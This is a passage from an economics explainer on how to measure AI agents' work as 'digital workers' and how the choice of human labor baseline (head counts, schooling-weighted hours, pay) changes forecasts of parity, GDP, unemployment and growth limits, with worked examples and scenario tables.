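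A figure for tokens per day is useful only if it counts the same kind of tokens as the supply estimate. An agent usually rereads its whole record at each step. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that in data from the software company JetBrains, the median call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it received back. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen.

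Suppose an agent uses 10 million tokens to do a person's daily work and reads 400 tokens for each one it writes, so it writes about 25,000. If a company's models read and write a total of 19 trillion tokens a day, they do the work of 1.9 million people. Dividing that total by the 25,000 written tokens alone would wrongly give 760 million people.

Token counts are not a good measure of work, even when they cover the same kind of tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents working on software tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, but that using more tokens did not lead to a higher success rate.

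Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks, tracking their token use and commits (saved changes to the company's code). Engineers made only about 10 percent more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. Commits leave out planning, research and review, and technical staff reported using an agent for something other than writing code in nearly nine of ten evaluations, so some of the extra tokens probably went to useful work that the study did not measure. But a forecaster who assumed that twice the tokens meant twice the work would have greatly overestimated the increase in commits.

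The error grows when usage rises quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, spending would grow 4,096-fold in a year, and nobody expects the researchers' output to grow that much.

### Agent work in human hours

Estimating how long a person would have taken on each request avoids the problem with tokens. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) did this for a random 0.1 percent of individual users of Codex, its agent for software and office work. The table shows the share of sampled users who had made at least one request above each time threshold by May 2026.

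| Estimated human time for the request | Share of users |
|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | 80.6% |
| More than 1 hour | 70.2% |
| More than 8 hours | 25.6% |

These are shares of people, not requests, so a user who delegated one full-day project among hundreds of quick questions counts in every row. A language model estimated the times, and OpenAI describes them as directional. The shares reflect what users asked for, whether or not Codex finished it.

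OpenAI also reports running time. By June 2026, the top 1 percent of its employees using Codex on a given day regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work that day, which requires at least three agents at once. An hour of running time doesn't equal an hour of human work, because an agent may spend that hour finishing a task that would take a person a day, or trying an approach that fails.

To calculate the number of digital workers from such data, a forecaster needs the total time humans would take to do the tasks that agents completed to an acceptable standard. OpenAI could estimate this total from its transcripts, but its report does not include it.

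### Which human is the unit?

The matched-task method expresses AI capacity as a number of professional programmers, because METR's tasks come from software work. The thinking-speed method counts people of any occupation, since a farmer thinks in words about as fast as a programmer. Epoch's estimate of 7 million combines the two methods, but it lies near the middle of the matched-task range, so its unit is better described as programmers.

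Epoch AI compares the 7 million with the world's working population, which it says is two orders of magnitude larger. Dividing 7 million by 3.6 billion workers gives 0.2 percent, but this counts a programmer and an average worker as the same unit, so average workers first have to be converted into programmer equivalents.

Years of schooling offer a simple way to convert average workers into programmers. Adults worldwide average 8.8 years of schooling, and a programmer with a degree has about 16. At a return of 10 percent per year of schooling, the average worker is worth exp(0.10 × (8.8 − 16)) = 0.49 programmers, so 3.6 billion workers equal about 1.75 billion programmers. Using this smaller number as the denominator doubles the ratio to 0.4 percent.

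Digital workers do cognitive tasks, so cognitive labor is a better denominator than all labor. The middle estimate of the world's supply is 1.16 billion cognitive worker-years, or about 0.76 billion after adjusting to the skill level of high-income countries. Relative to the average OECD adult, who has 12.3 years of schooling, a programmer counts as about 1.45 workers, so the world's cognitive labor equals roughly 0.53 billion programmers.

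A third conversion uses pay. Software engineers in the United States earn a median of $133,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). If the world's workers earn roughly $60 trillion a year in total, that would be enough to hire about 450 million engineers at that salary.

| Human baseline for 7 million digital workers | Size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All workers, by head count | 3.6 billion | 0.2% |
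| All workers, as programmers by schooling | 1.75 billion | 0.4% |
| Cognitive worker-years, unadjusted | 1.16 billion | 0.6% |
| Cognitive worker-years, as programmers | 0.53 billion | 1.3% |
| All workers, as programmers by pay | 0.45 billion | 1.6% |

The fourth row gives the fairest comparison, and its ratio is about seven times the uncorrected one. That ratio is probably somewhat too high, because the skill adjustment undervalues people in cognitive jobs. The last row exaggerates skill differences, because American engineers' pay reflects more than their skill.

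The same correction changes the comparison between the invented countries, A and B. Suppose each gets ten digital programmers who work eight hours a day all year, or 29,200 hours. By headcount, they equal a tenth of the 100 workers in each country. But they have 16 years of schooling, compared with an average of 13 in A and 7 in B, so each of their hours is worth 1.35 average hours in A and 2.46 in B. Their work therefore equals 39 percent of A's cognitive hours and 137 percent of B's.

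Programmers, nurses, and teachers aren't interchangeable even when they have the same amount of schooling, so these ratios are most reliable for work that resembles software development. For other occupations, a forecaster would need to measure how long people take, and how many tokens AI uses, on tasks from those occupations.

### Running at all hours

Some of these counts already include AI's ability to work through the night. Epoch divides the 19 trillion tokens OpenAI produces in 24 hours by the tokens for an eight-hour day, so tripling the 7 million to account for night work would count those hours twice. The only remaining adjustment is for weekends and holidays. A digital worker supplies 8 × 365 = 2,920 hours a year and the average human worker 43 × 52 = 2,236, so 7 million digital workers supply the hours of about 9 million people. This would raise the 1.3 percent ratio to 1.7 percent.

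Li and Bye's count differs because it is the number of agents running at one moment. Multiplying it by 4.2 is correct, provided the agents have work to do at night. An agent that stops at 7 p.m. with a question may wait until morning for an answer, which brings its useful hours closer to its supervisor's.

### Work that AI can't do or that people must check

Critics of digital-worker estimates point out that AI can't do whole jobs. In the February 2026 test, agents failed at all three tasks that an Epoch researcher gave them from his own job: rebuilding an interactive economic model, writing an article and moving an article onto a website. By October, Hong, Burnham and Bye had built a larger set of Epoch's regular tasks, on which the best models scored 65 percent on average (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The score is the share of a grading rubric that their work satisfied, so AI could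 not necessarily finish 65 percent of the tasks alone.

Denain and colleagues accept that their count applies only to tasks AI can do, so the human baseline should cover only those tasks too. If AI can do 40 percent of the world's cognitive work, the baseline falls from 0.53 to 0.21 billion programmers, and the same 7 million digital workers equal 3.3 percent of it instead of 1.3 percent. Narrowing the range of tasks makes AI capacity larger relative to the human baseline but limits how much of the economy AI can affect.

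Failed attempts and checking reduce the count itself:

net human-days saved = days of work attempted × (share accepted − checking time as a share of the human time)

If people accept half of what the 7 million digital workers produce and spend an hour checking each worker's daily output, the net contribution is 7 million × (0.5 − 0.125) = 2.6 million workers. If they accept 90 percent, it rises to 5.4 million. In both cases, checking would take about 875,000 people working full time, all skilled enough to spot errors the AI missed. AI can do some of the checking, but that uses tokens that could have gone to other work.

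### Capacity and demand

A company with enough chips to run a hundred million agents may not have enough customers to keep them busy. Li and Bye calculated that if only 20 percent of the projected computing power served paying customers at today's prices, annual revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Leading AI companies' annual revenue will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Unless demand grows faster, prices will have to fall or many of the agents will sit idle.

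So far, the shortage appears to be in supply rather than demand. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. But tokens are a poor measure of work, so demand for finished work may not be growing as fast.

The label "digital worker" also hides how uncertain and narrow the count is. The summary of Denain and colleagues' article says OpenAI could deploy "tens of millions" of digital workers, but the article's median is 7 million. The article compares that median with the 2.1 million employees of the world's largest employer, most of whom are not programmers. A forecaster who quotes the 7 million should say that it applies to OpenAI in October 2025, measures software-like work in programmer-days, and has an interval whose upper end is 750 times its lower end.

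## How each measure changes a forecast

Countries A and B have 100 workers each, but A has between 1 and 19 times as much cognitive labor as B, depending on the measure. The last column of the table compares B's people with AI that does 51,000 hours a year of A-quality cognitive work, which is what 30 of A's workers could do if they spent all their working hours on it.

| Measure of labor | A divided by B | AI's work relative to B's labor |
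|---|---|---|
| Head count | 1.0 | 30% |
| Cognitive hours | 1.94 | 97% |
| Cognitive hours, weighted by years of schooling | 3.54 | 177% |
| Cognitive hours, weighted by learning-adjusted schooling | 4.27 | 213% |
| Cognitive hours, weighted by skill inferred from migrants' wages | 7.7 | 386% |
| Wage bill for cognitive work | 19.4 | 971% |

The AI does the same work in every row. The importance of the choice of row depends on whether the forecaster uses the baseline to estimate when AI reaches parity with people, how much AI affects output, or the point at which a shortage of people stops growth.

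### Dating parity with human labor

Suppose AI capacity now equals C and grows by a factor g every year, while the human baseline stays at H. AI reaches parity when C × g^t = H, so

t = ln(H / C) ÷ ln g

A baseline k times larger adds ln k ÷ ln g years to a forecast, where g is the annual growth factor. Li's estimate of growth in the world's capacity to run agents gives g = 4.6, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection for AI research effort gives g = 25.

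| Size of the baseline error (k) | Delay at g = 4.6 | Delay at g = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.94 | 0.43 years | 0.21 years |
| 3 | 0.72 years | 0.34 years |
| 19.4 | 1.94 years | 0.92 years |

Even switching from a head count to a wage bill moves the date by less than two years. Errors in estimates of AI's work follow the same formula and are often larger. The upper end of the interval for OpenAI's digital workers in October 2025 is 750 times the lower end, a difference of 4.3 years at g = 4.6. A forecaster who cares only about the date should therefore spend more effort on counting AI's work than on refining the human figure.

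The formula assumes that growth stays constant, that each unit of AI capacity keeps the same value, and that AI can do all the work in the baseline. Growth in the human labor force hardly matters because it is a percent or less a year.

If AI growth slows, the size of the human baseline can determine whether AI ever reaches parity. Suppose capacity grows 4.6-fold in the first year and the logarithm of the annual growth factor then halves every year, so that the next two factors are 2.1 and 1.5. Capacity levels off at about 21 times its starting level. AI that starts at a tenth of the human baseline reaches parity in just over two years, but it never would if the baseline were three times larger.

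### From a share of tasks to GDP

Korinek and colleagues use the baseline as a share, so they don't need to know how many hours people work. Their September 2026 model projects the US economy to the start of 2030 under three scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. All three start from the same estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and performed 10 percent of the instances of those tasks.

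| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per instance, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of AI's instances done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
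| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the last year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Wage bill of cognitive occupations, against the path without AI | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |

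Multiplying the 60 percent labor share by the first three inputs gives the approximate rise in TFP. GDP rises by more because AI also attracts investment. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. At a capital share of 0.4, that adds about five percentage points to GDP growth, on top of the 3.1 from TFP.

The labor share falls because pay for automated tasks goes to the owners of capital. In the substantial scenario, AI performs 30 percent × 40 percent = 12 percent of all labor's task instances, and three-quarters of those, or 9 percent of the total, involve no worker. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy creates one new human task for every four that AI automates, so labor loses a net 6.75 percent of its tasks. That alone would lower the labor share from 60 to 56 percent, and the model's smaller effects nearly cancel each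 other out.

Unemployment depends on how quickly wages and workers adjust. Each month, employers lay off the cognitive workers they don't want at the current wage. That wage closes only half of its gap to the market-clearing level in a year. Laid-off workers can look for jobs in other occupations, but in normal times their search there is only 17 percent as effective as in their own field. This figure is based on the one in seven American job-finders who switch between cognitive and other work. Korinek and colleagues lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that switching is harder when many people try at once.

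The extreme scenario's 17.9 percent therefore depends as much on how quickly wages adjust as on AI. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would end up 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If the gap took seven years to halve, cognitive wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

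The size of the gain also depends on how readily investors supply capital, which Korinek and colleagues say is neither measured nor part of the scenarios. In the extreme scenario, if capital responds weakly, GDP is 21 percent above the path without AI and the average wage is 9 percent below it. If capital is available without limit at today's return, GDP is 43 percent above that path and the average wage is 30 percent above it.

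### The cognitive share sets the scale

Korinek and colleagues cap the affected tasks at the 62.4 percent cognitive share, so their three scenarios put 32, 48 and 80 percent of cognitive work within AI's reach by 2030. If AI affected all cognitive work and people used it for every instance, the substantial scenario's gain per instance would raise TFP by about 17 percent.

Their survey of the American public relies on the same 62.4 percent. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 adults which of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, AI would do as well as a skilled professional by 2030. The median respondent chose six. The researchers treated all eight tasks as 95 percent of cognitive work, so six out of eight became 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.624 = 44 percent of the economy's tasks. Together with answers about adoption and time savings, this gives a median GDP gain of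 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Using Karger and colleagues' 20.4 percent share for white-collar work instead, the researchers would have calculated from the same answers that AI could do only 15 percent of the economy's tasks.

To first order, every effect of AI on output in the model is proportional to the share of tasks AI affects, so a lower cognitive share reduces them all by the same proportion. Scaling the substantial scenario to a country with B's 25 percent share cuts the GDP gain from 8.3 to about 3.3 percent and the fall in the labor share from about 4 points to 1.6. The forecast also depends on how analysts measure the share. The next table applies the substantial scenario to A and B, with AI affecting 48 percent of cognitive work in both.

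| How the cognitive share is measured | Share in A | Share in B | TFP gain in A | TFP gain in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 67% | 8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Hours on cognitive tasks | 60% | 25% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Pay, if cognitive work earns twice as much per hour | 75% | 40% | 3.9% | 2.1% |

Weighting by pay instead of occupations makes B's gain almost five times as large. Pay is the right weight in principle because the formula rests on Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one activity raises the whole economy's productivity in proportion to the money spent on that activity. On the earlier assumptions, cognitive work accounts for about 32 percent of the world's working hours and 52 percent of its pay, so the TFP gain is 1.7 percent when weighted by hours and 2.7 percent when weighted by pay.

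Both world figures wrongly assume that firms adopt AI equally fast everywhere. In early 2026, working-age people in the Global South were 56 percent as likely to use generative AI as those in the Global North, according to Microsoft. Multiplying B's gain by 0.56 would lower it from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. That is too low, because part of the gap in use comes from fewer people in the South having cognitive jobs, which the 25 percent share already accounts for. A forecaster needs the rate of use among cognitive workers rather than among all working-age people.

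### Why estimates for the same country differ

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, introduced this use of Hulten's theorem and reached a much smaller number. He estimated that AI could affect 20 percent of US labor tasks, weighted by pay. Companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23 percent of those, and the average cost saving would be 14.4 percent:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

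Acemoglu estimates that TFP would rise by at most 0.66 percent in ten years and GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent, or up to 1.56 percent if investment responded more strongly. The substantial scenario's figure of 3.2 percent is almost five times his TFP estimate. In that scenario, AI performs 12 percent of tasks, 2.6 times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, and the saving on each task is 1.9 times as large.

Acemoglu took the saving from experiments with early chatbots and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision. He then lowered his estimate of the TFP gain to 0.53 percent because much of the remaining work is hard for AI to learn from data. Agents that finish a day's work on their own have made most of those inputs outdated, so his result better describes the effect of AI as it was in 2023 than its effect in the 2030s.

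*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updated the saving with new experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It found that each year of progress in the leading models cut the time to finish a task by 8 percent. Projecting such gains over ten years gave a productivity effect of 175.1 percent. The paper multiplied this by a 19.9 percent share of tasks and a 57 percent labor share to get a gain of about 20 percent, thirty times Acemoglu's.

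That calculation overstates the gain in two ways. A worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive cuts the labor cost of a task by 64 percent, not 175 percent. Using 64 percent lowers the gain to about 7 percent. The calculation also omits Acemoglu's estimate that AI would be profitable on only 23 percent of the tasks it could do, and including it lowers the gain again to 1.7 percent. This figure is probably too low, because AI has become much cheaper and is now profitable on more tasks.

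Both calculations start from nearly the same share of exposed tasks, so the thirtyfold difference does not come from the human baseline. For some other pairs of estimates, the baseline does contribute to the difference. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but defines a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. If every job in a country were 45 percent automatable, no jobs would be exposed under that definition, while a count of tasks would put the exposed share of work at 45 percent.

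*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI would raise world GDP over a decade by nearly 4 percent if it raises productivity quickly and by 1.3 percent if it does so slowly. The corresponding US gains are 5.6 and 1.9 percent. The model, built at the International Monetary Fund, scales AI's effect on productivity by each region's exposure to AI, readiness to adopt it and access to it.

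By some estimates, up to 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 42 percent in emerging markets and 26 percent in low-income countries. RIETI's *Perspectives from Around the World 223*, a column from a Japanese research institute, gives a gain of 2.7 percent for low-income countries in its faster scenario, half the 5.4 percent it gives for the United States. If gains were proportional to exposure, the ratio would be 0.43 (26/60) instead of 0.5. The model also includes readiness, trade and investment, but a country's mix of jobs accounts for much of the gap.

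### People as the limit on growth

In Epoch AI's *GATE*, a shortage of people can hold back the whole economy. Output depends on physical capital and on a labor composite T, which combines a fixed range of tasks:

T = [average over all tasks of (T_i)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of work done on task i. If AI can do the task, T_i is the number of people plus the number of digital workers assigned to it, so one digital worker replaces one person. Otherwise, T_i is the number of people alone. The parameter ρ defaults to −0.65, which makes the tasks complements.

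Now let AI do half of the tasks with an unlimited supply of digital workers. Because ρ is negative, those tasks add nothing to the average inside the brackets. Everyone moves to the other half, so each remaining task has twice as many people as before. The average is 0.5 × (2L)^−0.65, where L is the number of people, and raising it to the power 1/ρ gives 2.9 × 2L = 5.8L. The labor composite can therefore reach at most 5.8 times its all-human level. If AI can do a fraction f of tasks, the limit is

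maximum T ÷ L = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

With capital fixed and *GATE*'s default capital exponent of 0.35, output could rise 3.1-fold. If investment eventually raised capital in proportion to output, output could rise the full 5.8-fold.

*GATE*'s defaults leave less room for growth than that, because AI already performs 10 percent of tasks at the start. The default computing power can supply more than a trillion digital workers for that easiest tenth, an effectively unlimited number. The composite therefore starts at 1.3 times its all-human level, and automating half of all tasks can raise it only 4.4-fold from there.

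The 5.8 also depends heavily on ρ. Epoch AI averaged the values of ρ implied by published elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87. With half of tasks automated, the limit is 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.45 and about 200 at 0.87. This range is far wider than any plausible error in counting people.

### Skill weights and workers who cannot switch

Counting *GATE*'s 3.6 billion workers in skill-adjusted units would change how soon AI approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. Epoch AI sets TFP so that the model reproduces the world's initial output of $110 trillion, which means a smaller L comes with a higher TFP.

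Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and supplies 3.6 billion digital workers, each as productive as a trained programmer. If people also supply the equivalent of 3.6 billion programmers, the composite doubles. If the average person is about half as productive as a programmer, as years of schooling suggest, people supply the equivalent of 1.8 billion, and the same digital workers raise the composite 2.7-fold. With capital fixed, output rises by 57 percent in the first case and 92 percent in the second.

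Workers' ability to change tasks affects the limit itself. *GATE* offers only two settings, in which displaced workers either move freely to other tasks or never work again. When half of tasks are automated, the limit is 5.8 in the first setting and 2.9 in the second. The limit varies linearly between these values, so if half of the displaced workers find new tasks, it is about 4.4. Likewise, if all of them find new tasks but are 60 percent as productive as the people already doing those tasks, the limit is 4.6.

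*GATE* does not separate cognitive from physical tasks, so a forecaster who expects AI to take over only cognitive work has to choose f, and the value differs depending on whether it is based on hours or pay.

| Cognitive work as a share of the world total | What displaced workers do | Limit on the labor composite |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, by hours | All move, and everyone is equally productive | 2.7 |
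| 52%, by pay | All move and stay as productive as their old pay implied | 6.4 |
| 52%, by pay | All move and become as productive as the average worker in their new jobs | 4.5 |
| 52%, by pay | None move | 3.1 |

The third row is the most sensible of the four for a forecast over decades. Pay measures how much of the economy AI can take over, while a head count measures how many people are free to do other work. Pay is a poor measure of that freed labor because an accountant who earned twice as much as a builder would not build twice as much after moving into construction. For a forecast of the next few years, the last row is probably more accurate.

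The limit also rises in proportion to the human labor force, so the forecast depends on how fast that labor force grows. *GATE*'s default is 0.25 percent a year. Epoch AI weighted countries' population growth by GDP per person, which gave about 0.5 percent, then halved that to allow for falling birth rates. The starting labor force, however, is a plain head count without that weighting. The number of adults will grow by about 27 percent by 2050, compared with 6 percent at *GATE*'s rate, so using a head count for growth too would raise the limit in 2050 by about a fifth. But most of those additional adults will live in poor countries, and they can relieve a shortage of nurses in Ohio only if they migrate.

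If AI can substitute for people in every kind of work, the limit disappears. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) combines human and artificial labor with a formula like *GATE*'s, but with ρ between 0 and 1, which makes the two substitutes. At ρ = 0.5 and equal weights, having 1,000 times as much artificial labor as human labor gives a combined input of 266 times human labor. Doubling the number of people would then raise the combined input by less than 3 percent, whereas in *GATE* it would double the ceiling. The accuracy of the human baseline therefore matters most to forecasters who expect some human work to remain essential.

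### Measuring from the path without AI

Korinek and colleagues measure AI's effect against an economy in which AI never spread, where GDP grows by 2 percent a year and the labor force by 0.33 percent. In their modest scenario, GDP is 14.5 percent higher in 2030 than in 2024, but it would have been 12.7 percent higher without the spread of AI. AI therefore raises 2030 GDP by 1.6 percent, about a ninth of the change that a simple before-and-after comparison would show.

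Using observed human labor as the denominator causes a different error, because AI reduces that labor. Suppose that in 2030 AI does cognitive work equal to half of what people would have done without it. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment has fallen by 21.5 percent since mid-2026, so dividing by observed employment gives 64 percent instead of 50. Dividing by the cognitive wage bill, which has fallen by 31 percent, gives 72 percent. The ratio would keep rising for a while even if AI capacity stopped growing, as employers finished laying people off. Observed labor is the right denominator only for describing how people and AI divide the work at that moment.

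Measures of quality per hour have the opposite problem. In the substantial scenario, a worker using AI on a task is 57 percent more productive at it. A forecaster who estimates workers' skill from their output or pay in 2030 would count some of that gain as human capital and then again as AI's contribution.

A baseline from surveys taken in 2024 or 2025 needs little correction for AI's effects on the whole economy, though programmers' hours and output probably do need correcting. By Korinek and colleagues' estimates, AI performed 0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4 percent of the economy's task instances in mid-2026, enough to raise TFP by about 0.3 percent. Data from later years will need more correction, which will depend on a model because nobody can directly observe what would have happened without AI.

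### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure | Measure that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI do as much mental work as people? | Cognitive hours, converted into the kind of worker that AI's capacity is counted in | Head count of all workers |
| How many people might lose their jobs? | Head count by occupation | Efficiency units or pay, which give low-paid workers less weight |
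| How much could AI raise output? | Share of pay earned on the tasks AI affects | Share of jobs |
| How much income could move from workers to owners of AI? | Annual wage bill for those tasks | Lifetime earnings, which depend on workers' ages |
| Where will firms adopt AI first? | Local cost of an hour of reference-quality work, at market exchange rates | Wages adjusted for local prices |
| How far can output rise before people hold it back? | Labor available for tasks AI cannot do, and how easily others can join it | One national total |
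| How much could AI speed up research? | Effective researchers and their growth rate | All cognitive workers |
| How productive would B's workers be in better surroundings? | Migrants' wages or tests of adult skills | Wages in B |

Using the wrong row can make a forecast badly wrong. B's cognitive wage bill would pay for only 5,250 hours of work in A. A forecaster who values AI's work at A's wages and compares it with B's wage bill would conclude that AI had reached parity with B's workers once it supplied 5,250 hours. That is a tenth of the cognitive hours that people in B work, and even after adjusting for schooling, AI would be doing only 18 percent as much as they do.

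The wage bill is the right measure for calculating compensation for displaced workers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose 31 percent of their 37 percent share of GDP, or 11.6 percent of the GDP the country would have had. Because GDP is a third larger, a transfer of about 9 percent of actual GDP would restore their income. A head count could not produce that number because it leaves out what the displaced workers earned.

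Some forecasts need two measures. Korinek and colleagues predict both output, which depends on cognitive workers' share of pay, and unemployment, which depends on the number of cognitive workers. They can use the same cognitive share, 62.4 percent, for both only because all workers in their model start on the same wage. If cognitive workers earned twice as much as others, their share of pay would be 77 percent. AI that affected the same fraction of cognitive work would raise TFP by 4.0 percent in the substantial scenario instead of 3.2 percent, but the number of people affected would stay the same.
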